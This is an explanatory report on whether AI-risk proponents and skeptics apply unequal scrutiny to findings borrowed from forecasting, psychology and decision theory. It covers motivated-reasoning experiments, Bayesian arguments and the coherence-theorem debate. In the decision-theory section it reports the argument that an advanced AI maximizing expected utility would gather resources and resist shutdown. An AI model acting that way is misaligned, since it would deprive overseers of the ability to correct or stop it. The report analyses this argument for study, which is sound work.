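# Do AI-risk proponents and skeptics judge borrowed findings by different standards?

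## How findings from other fields enter the AI-risk debate

The debate over catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is about whether AI systems more capable than people could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and what people should do about that now. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can settle the question by counting past cases. People on every side instead rely on results from older fields, such as theorems about rational choice from decision theory, models of growth and delegation from economics, experiments on judgment from psychology, and models of arms races from game theory. An *imported finding* is a result from another field that someone uses as a premise in an argument about AI risk. Each side accuses the other of accepting the imported findings that suit it and scrutinizing the rest.

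### The two camps

In this report, a *proponent* holds that advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, and a *skeptic* holds that this risk is small or distant, or that the case for it is badly argued. Both terms are meant neutrally.

The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes extinction, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 25% to things going "really, really badly." These estimates aren't directly comparable, because Hubinger's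 covers extinction within ten years, while Amodei's covers any very bad outcome.

Among skeptics, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thinks doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. But he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously and wants independent oversight of AI, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*.

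Many people fit neither camp. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* rejects both the view that AI will probably kill everyone and the view that such warnings are marketing. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* cites a large survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or something as bad at 5% to 10%, which doesn't clearly fit either camp. Working in safety doesn't place someone in a camp either. In Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the doomsday arguments "sci-fi." People can also take the risk seriously and still think a particular argument for it is bad, so their conclusions are a poor guide to the standards they apply.

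### The four steps of an import

The AI-risk debate has borrowed from research on forecasting, for example. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades studying people who predict political and economic events. Some of them, called "superforecasters," do unusually well. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which superforecasters and AI experts tried to persuade each other. The median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

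In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took up these numbers in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Their main advice is to use neither. They add, though, that anyone who does put stock in such estimates should prefer the superforecasters'. The import runs like this:

1. **The source result.** People with training in forecasting predict events better than experts in the subject do.
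2. **Its standing in its own field.** Narayanan and Kapoor present this as an important insight from past research, and don't go into how firmly the field holds it.
3. **The transfer assumption.** What held in the source field also holds for the AI case. Here, the trained forecasters' advantage survives the move from geopolitics to human extinction.
4. **The conclusion about AI.** The 0.38% deserves more weight than the 3%.

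The transfer assumption is a problem because the same essay argues at length that forecasting skill does not carry over to predicting AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if someone with a fine record of predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, that record would be no reason to believe the prediction.

They also argue mathematically that it takes a very large number of forecasts to show from track records that a forecaster exaggerates very rare dangers. Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below a floor ε of 1%, and so exaggerates every very rare danger. The floor matters for only a fraction ε of events. On those events, it lowers G's logarithmic score (the log of the probability given to what happened) by only about ε, so the average gap between F and G is about ε². Scores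 vary from event to event with a variance of roughly 0.1, so detecting the gap takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it takes 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

If that's right, no realistic track record can show which forecasters avoid exaggerating tiny risks, and Tetlock's result gives little reason to rank the two groups on this question. Even with the "if you must use a number" framing, the ranking still depends on Tetlock's result transferring to tiny risks. One could defend a weaker claim, that training against bias helps a little everywhere. But the slip is in an aside, and Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim, that governments shouldn't rely on any of these numbers, doesn't depend on it.

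Each step has a typical fault. When citing the source result, writers may leave out other relevant results. For example, a proponent may quote the 3% because AI experts know AI, but never mention the research on how poorly subject experts forecast. The economist Robin Hanson has complained that writers on AI risk omit results from the literature on delegation in the same way. When describing the result's standing, writers may hide a dispute and present a finding that many specialists doubt as settled. They may test the transfer assumption only when the result is unwelcome. Finally, they may overstate the conclusion, turning "trained forecasters gave a lower number" into "forecasters have shown that the risk is negligible."

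A finding is *welcome* to a person if it supports their view and *unwelcome* if it cuts against it. *Asymmetric scrutiny* means applying a stricter standard to unwelcome findings than to welcome ones of equal quality. The quality must be equal because careful readers are harder on weak studies than on strong ones, whichever view the studies support. One harsh review therefore doesn't prove asymmetric scrutiny. The accuser has to compare how the same person judged a welcome finding and an unwelcome one of similar quality.

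*Selective import* means borrowing a field's welcome results while leaving out its unwelcome results or internal disputes. It doesn't require any scrutiny, since a person who has read only half of a literature will do it without meaning to. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to US federal agencies, makes a related distinction between "issue advocates," who bring evidence that narrows the options, and "honest brokers," who bring evidence that widens them. Selective import is close to issue advocacy, except that readers of a scientific argument may not know they are reading advocacy.

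Writers can also test whether a finding that supports their side applies to AI. Pinker had objected that intelligence isn't a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to humans to superhuman machines. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replied with a finding that Pinker has written about favorably: people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, a pattern that psychologists call *g*. Alexander considers whether the pattern is limited to humans, and cites studies that found something similar in rats, primates and birds. He then considers whether it is limited to living things, and answers that the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast politics best.

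Here the transfer assumption is explicit, so a critic can challenge it. A critic might say that abilities which all improve with each new generation of models will correlate whether or not they share a cause, or might object that Alexander reports the animal studies as unanimous. Pinker isn't clearly applying a double standard either, because *g* describes differences between people, and one can accept it without accepting a single scale of intelligence that runs from mice to machines.

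### The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy

Skeptics say that claims about AI catastrophe don't have to meet the standards that other claims do. The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, complains that anecdotes outweigh studies in the field and that companies treat peer review of their claims as optional. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* laments that, after Coxon's resignation, journalists simply assumed the people making the technology must know best. The complaint isn't confined to skeptics. Emily Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, calls the issue incredibly serious but still faults Coxon for offering no proof or specific examples.

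AI as Normal Technology makes the most careful argument against using forecasts of AI extinction to justify restrictions. A forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter by induction from similar past events or by deduction from a trusted model, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts. AI extinction has no similar past events and no such model, so forecasters must rely on personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork that looks like measurement. They argue that a state owes people a better justification for restricting their freedom. In a footnote, they call the burden of evidence "asymmetric" and explain that they examine reasons why forecasts might be too high, but not reasons why they might be too low, because people use high estimates to justify restrictions.

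Narayanan and Kapoor openly apply unequal scrutiny, and they give a reason for it. Their reason is the burdens the policy would impose, which is different from disliking the result. But it covers only part of what the essay claims. They also assert that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, which is a judgment about the same quantity they say nobody can estimate. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, asked whether uncertainty doesn't apply to both sides.

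A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, set off a more heated exchange. Its author, a skeptic, objects to stories that stand in for evidence, to predictive models that rest on their builders' intuitions, and to "evidence mismatch," which means using evidence for one thing as evidence for another. That last one is a complaint about transfer. The example is a benchmark from the research group METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, mostly in software. The author denies that it is evidence of progress elsewhere, since computers can check code automatically and few other kinds of work are like that. The logical point is fair, but progress did not stay in software. By October 2026 Alexander could point to an internal OpenAI model that had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. (Mathematics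 is another field where computers can check answers, so the example doesn't dispose of the worry entirely.)

In the replies, one commenter noted that the post's author demands academic consensus but relies on two blog posts to dismiss a model they dislike. Another asked what the neutral criterion for "evidence" was and, if it was peer review, what evidence showed that peer review works, given how many published studies have failed to replicate. The author conceded that peer review only removes the worst papers, and said that the real test is whether a result survives criticism after publication. That standard is sensible and applies to skeptics' sources too. By then the argument had moved from whether proponents have any evidence to how much they need. The commenter held that keeping the status quo is also a decision under uncertainty. The author replied that money not spent on AI can go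 to causes with better evidence.

Proponents of regulation also complain that "show us the evidence" is a familiar way to stall. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect examples of the demand, including Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of a California AI safety bill and an essay by the venture capitalist Martin Casado. They then present three unattributed quotations, which are hard to tell apart, and ask readers to guess which is about AI. One is from a doctor's testimony to Congress on tobacco in 1965, one from a physicist's case against climate action in 1990, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing the California bill. They also report that five of the seventeen signatories of a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the article didn't disclose.

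The tobacco comparison is also borrowed from another field, so the four steps apply to it. The borrowed historical cases (tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer, climate change) are all ones where the alarm turned out to be right, and a fair sample would include false alarms. The comparison is also weak in one respect, because tobacco companies denied the danger of their product, while Amodei and Hubinger advertise the danger of theirs. It works better for investors and companies that do play down the risk.

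Skeptics have their own favorite precedent. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recalls that in 1942 scientists working toward the atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it couldn't, and the first test went ahead three years later. The essay assumes that this discipline carries over to any technology. But the physicists had a theory that let them calculate the answer, and Narayanan and Kapoor say AI lacks one. The people building the bomb also did the checking before they set it off, and a proponent could ask AI companies to do the same.

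Casper and colleagues' stronger argument doesn't depend on history. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they go about it through requirements to register large models, assess risks and report incidents. Thin evidence can justify delaying a ban, but it is a bad reason to delay a reporting rule, because the rule is how a government would get the evidence. They expect the burden on companies to be light, mainly because the biggest developers have already promised to take some of the more demanding steps. Those promises are weak evidence about the burden on developers who have made none. Still, the proposal is closer to the skeptics' position than the rhetoric suggests, since *AI as Normal Technology* also favors policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. *The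 California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a similar middle position, counting prediction and historical experience as evidence alongside observed harm.

Another charge of unequal treatment concerns benefits. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports from US state committees, found that lawmakers consistently described AI as bringing large benefits and treated its spread as unavoidable, which left only the risks to debate. The study raises the question of what evidence of benefits would justify that spread. A legislator who wants proof of harm but takes the benefits on trust is applying two standards, although this bears on AI's present uses at least as much as on extinction.

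Not every proponent wants standards of evidence lowered. A 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, by a writer who fears extinction from AI, compares science to a court. Courts exclude rumors that might well be informative, because rules that everyone can check are safer than trusting each judge's hunches. Such rules also make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of human carbon emissions in 1896, some eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus. The writer generally prefers this slowness to looser norms, which the writer expects would produce vaccine bans sooner than good AI policy, but thinks that with AI the delay has a serious chance of being fatal.

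## Why people scrutinize unwelcome findings harder, and when they are right to

Showing that people scrutinize unwelcome findings harder requires comparing how they judge a welcome finding and an unwelcome one of equal quality. Real studies rarely come in such pairs, because they differ in much besides their results. Psychologists can instead invent two studies, or one study with two possible results, and see how people whose opinions they know judge each version.

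### Experiments with matched evidence

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and picked 48 with firm views, half in favor and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time, and the other compared neighboring states. Supporters and opponents rated the studies differently, and the methods couldn't explain this because the researchers varied which method went with which result.

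Students rated how well each study had been done on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave an average of 1.5 to the study that found deterrence and −1.6 to the one that didn't. Opponents rated both below zero, but were much harder on the study that found deterrence, giving it an average of −2.1 and the other −0.3.

The students also reported, at two points, how far each study had changed their minds. After seeing only a result, both groups said they had moved in the direction it supported. Supporters, for example, reported moving 0.7 points against the death penalty after reading that it didn't deter. The researchers then showed them the study's method, some criticisms of it and the replies, which gave them something to argue with. The same supporters now reported that the unwelcome study had moved them 0.7 points *toward* the death penalty.

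Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) studied when people stop checking. According to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, they told volunteers that a drop of saliva on a test strip would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some believed that a color change meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color. Volunteers waited much longer before accepting the result when no change was the bad news. In another experiment described there, volunteers judged a student by turning over cards of mostly damning information. They stopped after a few cards unless they liked the student, in which case they kept turning cards to find something nice to say.

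A reader can be biased even when all of their objections are correct. If they check unwelcome studies until they find a flaw, but check welcome ones only briefly, they will end up with a long list of real flaws, mostly in the unwelcome studies. Replying to the objections one by one won't expose this uneven checking.

*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found the same pattern with arguments. People spent longer on those that contradicted their beliefs and tried harder to refute them, and so judged them weaker. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reported two experiments, with 126 and 136 participants, on arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Participants favored their own side even when told to set their feelings aside and be objective. Seth Herd, who studied the brain basis of cognitive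 biases before switching to AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), summarizes the results in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*. Among participants with strong beliefs and more political knowledge, the bias in ratings reached 30% to 40%. These participants spent 25% to 50% longer on opposing arguments and used most of the extra time to disparage them.

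In all these experiments, the experimenters chose the evidence that people saw, but selective import starts earlier, with what people choose to read. Hart and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, pooled experiments in which people chose between material that supported their known view and material that challenged it. Across 300 experimental conditions, people preferred the supporting material by 0.36 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.39). *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* translates that as 1.92 supporting pieces for every opposing one. This overstates the effect in many cases, because 1.92 is an odds ratio. If people read half of what is on offer, an odds ratio of 1.92 means they pick about 58% of the supporting pieces and 42% of the opposing ones, a ratio of 1.4 to 1.

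The preference for agreeable material also varied widely around the average. It was 0.51 on issues tied to people's lasting values and 0.24 on others. People who were confident in their view showed less of it (0.23) than people who weren't (0.45). In the 11 conditions where opposing material was more useful for the task, such as preparing for a debate, Hart and colleagues found that the preference reversed, to −0.39. This is mildly encouraging for the AI-risk debate, where people often need to know the other side's case. But a debater may read the other side's studies only to find their flaws, which replaces selective import with asymmetric scrutiny. Also, 84% of the conditions used university students, so the numbers may not apply to professional researchers.

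In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined whether American liberals or conservatives do this more. They pooled 51 experiments, with over 18,000 participants, that tested whether people rate otherwise identical information more favorably when it supports their politics. The average correlation between people's ratings and how well the information fit their politics was 0.245. It was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, which Ditto and colleagues count as no difference.

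Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, replied that these studies don't show equal bias. They argued that the choice of studies favored finding symmetry, and that the experiments measure rational updating rather than bias. In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), Ditto's team answered that the studies covered the central issues of American politics and compared the two sides fairly. Even if Ditto's team is right, their finding that both sides are equally biased is about liberals and conservatives. It is shaky to assume that the same holds for proponents and skeptics of AI risk, because those camps are small and partly made up of specialists, and people join them for reasons that have little to do with party.

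### What failed to replicate

Lord, Ross and Lepper claimed that people rate welcome studies as better, and that mixed evidence drives opposing groups further apart, an effect they called attitude polarization. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment online with 118 people and again found that people rated the welcome study higher. The gap between the ratings of the two studies was 3.24 points among supporters of the death penalty and 2.81 among opponents, compared with 3.1 and 1.8 in the original.

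The evidence for polarization is much weaker. Participants in both experiments reported that their attitudes had become more extreme, and Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization in self-reports. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after has found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that real polarization happens but is infrequent.

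The original experiment also had no control group, since every student read the same mixture of evidence. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, supporters and opponents both shifted their views in the direction of the evidence they read. People can therefore call a study weak and still move toward its conclusion, so a harsh review is poor evidence that the reviewer learned nothing from the study.

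Two related claims have also held up poorly. Herd reports that the "backfire effect", in which contrary evidence leaves people more convinced than before, is real but rare. It appeared for beliefs about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq but not in other, fairly similar cases. Herd says that "motivated numeracy" hasn't replicated. This was the claim that people who are good with numbers are *more* biased about political data, because they use their skill to explain away what they dislike. He adds that knowledge and intelligence don't usually reduce bias, so the failure to replicate doesn't show that experts are less biased.

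The findings that have held up show that people judge unwelcome evidence more harshly and prefer to read welcome evidence, but usually still shift their views when the evidence is against them. Anyone who dismisses an opponent in the AI debate as someone evidence can't persuade is relying on the findings that held up worst.

### Bias in judgments about AI

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, tested whether attitudes to AI distort how people read data about it. In two preregistered experiments in Germany, with 1,692 and 2,464 participants, people read small tables of results. One version showed 348 people satisfied and 98 dissatisfied with how human clerks had processed their parking permits, and 202 satisfied and 41 dissatisfied with a fully automated AI system. The clerks had more satisfied customers, but the AI had the higher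 satisfaction rate, 83% against 78%. Other participants saw the same numbers with the neutral labels "Municipality A" and "Municipality B," or saw the numbers swapped so that the clerks did better.

Participants' attitudes to AI affected whether they got the answer right when the labels were about AI, but not when they were neutral. Compared with people who saw neutral labels, participants were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the right answer when it strongly fitted their attitude to AI, and more than 20 points less likely when it strongly clashed. Hemesath and Tepe found a similar pattern for the safety of self-driving cars. For predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend, they found only that people were less likely to choose the right answer when it was unwelcome. Wanting stricter regulation of AI mattered much less than liking or disliking AI.

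In the parking task, participants picked the right answer out of two only 52% of the time on average, about as often as if they had guessed. Many of them probably never worked out the rates and may have guessed according to their attitude. That would still be a bias, but it isn't the same as scrutinizing a study harder. The averages for the cars (66%) and the prisoners (61%) were higher, so guessing is a less complete explanation there. The participants were also ordinary citizens judging AI in public services, so the results may not apply to specialists arguing about extinction.

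Herd tries to show how modest laboratory effects, often around 10% each, could combine into a large bias in how people think about AI risk. A person picks a way to frame the question, chooses what to read, judges it, and later remembers some of it. Biases at these stages usually push the same way, and each stage feeds the next, so Herd multiplies them. He then counts every stage a second time because people also absorb the biases of those they trust.

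He expresses each bias as a factor that multiplies the odds on a belief. (Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't, so 50% is odds of 1.) For a "typical thinker," his figures are:

| Stage | Own bias | Bias absorbed from others | Basis for the figure on own bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | 1.25 | 1.25 | A "pure wild guess," in his words |
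| Selecting evidence | 1.9 | 2 | The average from Hart and colleagues |
| Evaluating evidence | 1.12 | 1.12 | His rough conversion of results on political bias |
| Remembering evidence | 1.1 | 1.1 | Studies that range from 10% down to zero or a reversal |

The product is about 9. Because the biases don't always point the same way, Herd reduces it to 6.6, using a correlation of 0.7 that is also a guess. Someone who should be at 50% then ends up at 86%. Herd gets 58% for a very careful person and 97% for a motivated person in an echo chamber.

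Herd clearly labels his guesses and invites readers to substitute their own numbers. The whole column for bias absorbed from others is a guess, based on the assumption that social influence is about as strong as one's own bias. Using only the three figures backed by some measurement gives 1.9 × 1.12 × 1.1, or about 2.3, which would move a typical thinker from 50% to 70%. Even that is a high estimate, because the 1.9 comes from the odds ratio discussed above, and reading twice as many supporting pieces doesn't double the odds on a belief. The effect depends on how strong each piece is and whether the reader accounts for having chosen them.

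Herd's argument that biases compound is stronger than his total. If someone reads selectively and then judges selectively, the second bias adds to the first, and AI risk offers little feedback to correct either. Herd applies the argument to both camps. He thinks a wish for a bright future can bias people, and so can an identity built on being willing to "look doom in the face."

### The Bayesian defense

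Scrutinizing unwelcome findings harder can also be good reasoning. If a living-room thermometer shows 70°C, the sensible conclusion is that it is broken. Skeptics rely on the same logic when they argue against AI doom by saying that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, shows how much extra scrutiny this logic justifies.

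Suppose a study tests a hypothesis H and has a 0.7 probability of being sound. A sound study reports the truth, and an unsound one is equally likely to come out for or against H. The study comes out against H. If H is true, this can happen only if the study is unsound and comes out against H, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If H is false, a sound study always comes out against it and an unsound one does so half the time, so the probability is 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85.

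In this example, a believer gave H a probability of 0.9 before seeing the study, and a doubter gave it 0.1. The believer's probability of seeing this result was 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.22. A sound study would find against H only if H were false, so the believer's probability of a sound study with this result was 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. For the believer, the probability that the study is sound should now be 0.07/0.22, or 0.32. For the doubter, the same calculation gives 0.63/0.78, or 0.81.

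Both readers started out thinking the study was 70% likely to be sound, and neither has made a mistake. Yet the believer now thinks it is probably unsound, while the doubter still thinks it is probably sound.

The believer should still become less confident in H, and would be biased to discard the study and stay at 0.9. The part of that 0.22 in which H is true is 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135, so the believer's probability for H should drop from 0.9 to 0.135/0.22, or about 0.61. The doubter's should drop from 0.1 to about 0.02. Both multiply their odds on H by the same factor, 0.15/0.85.

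A subtler mistake is to count the doubt twice. The believer lowers their trust in the study from 0.7 to 0.32 because it contradicts H, and then uses 0.32 instead of 0.7 to decide how much the study should change their belief in H. This leaves the probability of H at 0.82 when it should be 0.61, even though it feels rigorous.

Discarding unwelcome studies causes the most error when there are several of them. If three such studies find against H, and their flaws are independent, the believer's confidence in H should fall from 0.9 to 0.61, then 0.22, then 0.05. A believer who discards each study as it arrives, with a reasonable objection every time, stays at 0.9.

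In the same example, if the believer reads one study for H and one against it, the two cancel out and the believer's probability for H stays at 0.9. But the believer should now rate the welcome study as sound with probability 0.74 and the unwelcome one with probability 0.08. The doubter's ratings are the reverse. So two unbiased readers would disagree about which study was better, much as the Stanford students did in the 1979 experiment, but they wouldn't polarize. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that even polarization is consistent with unbiased evaluation of the evidence.

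### Why harsh criticism alone doesn't show bias

People with different prior beliefs can reasonably judge the same finding differently, which makes it hard to show that the other camp is applying a double standard. Superforecasters in one tournament estimated a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. A proponent who thinks extinction is likely has some reason to suspect that the forecasters didn't understand the technology, while a skeptic has some reason to think they did. If the proponent writes a long critique of the tournament and the skeptic praises it, both might be updating their beliefs correctly. Critiques rarely report what the writer believed beforehand and how far the finding moved them, and a reader would need to know both to tell. Asking whether the proponent would have accepted the same tournament with the opposite result doesn't settle the matter, because even an unbiased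 person who thought extinction likely would have found that result more credible.

Herd cites Andrew Little's formal proof of the general point. If researchers don't know people's prior beliefs and have only a stand-in for their motives, such as party membership, then any pattern that looks like motivated reasoning could also come from an unmotivated person with different priors. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still lists how to identify motivated reasoning as one of the field's open questions.

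The defense takes the prior as given, so a believer who reached 0.9 by accepting welcome studies uncritically will carry that error into every later judgment. It works best for people whose confidence comes from a good track record, but nobody has one on AI catastrophe. Herd objects that it also requires people to assume their own priors, and the people they trust, are better than the other side's.

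Having a reason to doubt an unwelcome finding does not excuse everything a reviewer might do. MacCoun (1998), a review of research on biased interpretation of evidence, starts from the sociologist Robert Merton's norms of science, which include judging work by impersonal criteria. A believer may privately doubt a study because of its result. But if the believer publishes that doubt as a low rating of the study's *methods*, readers who share the belief will mark the study down a second time for the same reason.

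Some experiments separate motives from priors. Herd describes one by Celniker and Ditto (2024), who measured people's prior beliefs directly and found that their preferences had a separate effect on how they rated a study's methods. In another, by Dawson and colleagues (2002), people had to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. About 50% chose correctly when the rule implied that they might die early, compared with about 15% otherwise. A stronger prior against dying young doesn't explain why they did better at logic, though it might explain why they wanted the rule to be false. The results from the German tables are also hard to excuse, since participants were asked what the numbers showed, and a prior about AI doesn't change the arithmetic. However, Hemesath and Tepe allow that some participants may have treated the numbers as coming from a source they distrusted.

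Herd considers the direct evidence limited, and concludes that a good part of the measured bias is probably motivated, but not all of it.

Leniency toward weak evidence may reveal more than harshness toward strong evidence, because the Bayesian defense explains why someone would doubt a good study that contradicts what they know. In *Believe What You Will*, a psychology dissertation, Jettinghoff (2025) tested for leniency and found that people also count anecdotes, or a single non-expert's opinion, as evidence when these support a conclusion they like. Many participants approved of letting moral goals influence what they believe about facts. Others said that only accuracy should count, and in most of the experiments they acted that way. But when Jettinghoff gave them a moral reason to prefer one conclusion, they too began to treat favorable anecdotes as evidence.

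## Expected-utility theorems: what they prove and what they are cited for

A theorem can't fail to replicate, but people who borrow one can still forget its assumptions or apply it where those assumptions don't hold. Since 2007, proponents have used theorems from decision theory to argue that a sufficiently capable AI will act as if it were maximizing a single numerical score. Many add that such an AI would be dangerous.

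### The theorem and its four axioms

The best known of these theorems is the one that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It is about preferences between *lotteries*, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. X ≿ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y means that it strictly prefers X. The mixture pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The axioms are:

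- *Completeness:* for any X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. The agent can compare everything.
- *Transitivity:* if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- *Independence:* if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for any p between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity:* if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse. Nothing is so good or so bad that its probability stops mattering.

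An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u that assigns each outcome a number such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their *expected utility*. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of probability × utility over its possible outcomes.

Independence is the least obvious axiom. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents, illustrates it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) with a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Suppose someone prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires u($1M) > 0.9 × u($5M). The second requires 0.45 × u($5M) > 0.5 × u($1M). Doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5M) > u($1M), which contradicts the first, so no utility function fits both preferences.

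Nothing in the theorem concerns losing money, gaining power or building machines. Using the axioms to make a prediction about AI requires a reason to think that an AI will obey them.

### Money pumps

The usual reason for obeying the axioms is that agents who break them will sometimes pay for something they could have kept for free. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an academic in 1955 choosing between three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each has more prestige for slightly less pay, but prefers C to A, because that difference in pay is large. The academic starts with A, and the dean offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, each for a $20 bribe. The academic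 accepts every offer and ends up with the original contract, $60 poorer.

This only works on people who don't look ahead. If the academic knows all three offers in advance, they can see that taking B would lead to paying for A again. They prefer C to that, so they take C and stop.

Gustafsson therefore redesigns the pump. The academic still holds A, and now gets up to three offers, with the game ending as soon as they accept one:

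1. Pay a small fee and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

Refusing all three offers would leave them with A for free. But at the third offer they would take C, which they prefer to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus a fee. If the fee is small enough, they prefer A minus the fee, so this time they lose money because they look ahead.

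The argument relies on a principle that Gustafsson calls *Decision-Tree Separability*: whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still reachable, not on what the agent turned down earlier. Much of the dispute over AI depends on whether this principle holds.

### The argument about AI

In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility from avoiding "vulnerabilities" alone, without assuming the axioms. Yudkowsky's essay places such results in a large family of "coherence theorems," which tie expected utility to avoiding *dominated strategies*. A strategy is dominated if another available one would leave the agent better off in some way it cares about and worse off in none.

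In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples for nothing. No consistent exchange rate between apples and oranges explains her trades.

The *coherence argument* applies this to AI:

1. There are theorems showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as if maximizing expected utility.
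2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will act as if maximizing expected utility.

Writers often go on to say that such an AI would pursue goals single-mindedly, gather resources and resist shutdown.

Yudkowsky acknowledges the gaps in premise 1 in a footnote, where he describes his demonstrations as "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist." He thinks the real argument is the complete class theorem, which he says he doesn't know how to reduce to a simple demonstration. But in the main text he writes that failing to fit expected utility "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies." Arbital's reference page *Coherence theorems* moves just as quickly from saying that "we might be able to prove some kind of theorem" to saying that coherence theorems are broadly of this sort.

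### Thornley's objection

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley (EJT) examined the theorems people cite for premise 1 and found that none supports it.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it doesn't support premise 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility | They have nothing to do with dominated strategies |
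| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that are certain to lose | They restrict beliefs and leave preferences free |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It covers neither preferences nor losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

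Omohundro's derivation doesn't fill the gap either. Thornley points out that Omohundro overlooked completeness and continuity. Omohundro said he was simplifying an argument from a 1987 paper, but Thornley notes that the paper assumes every axiom except independence.

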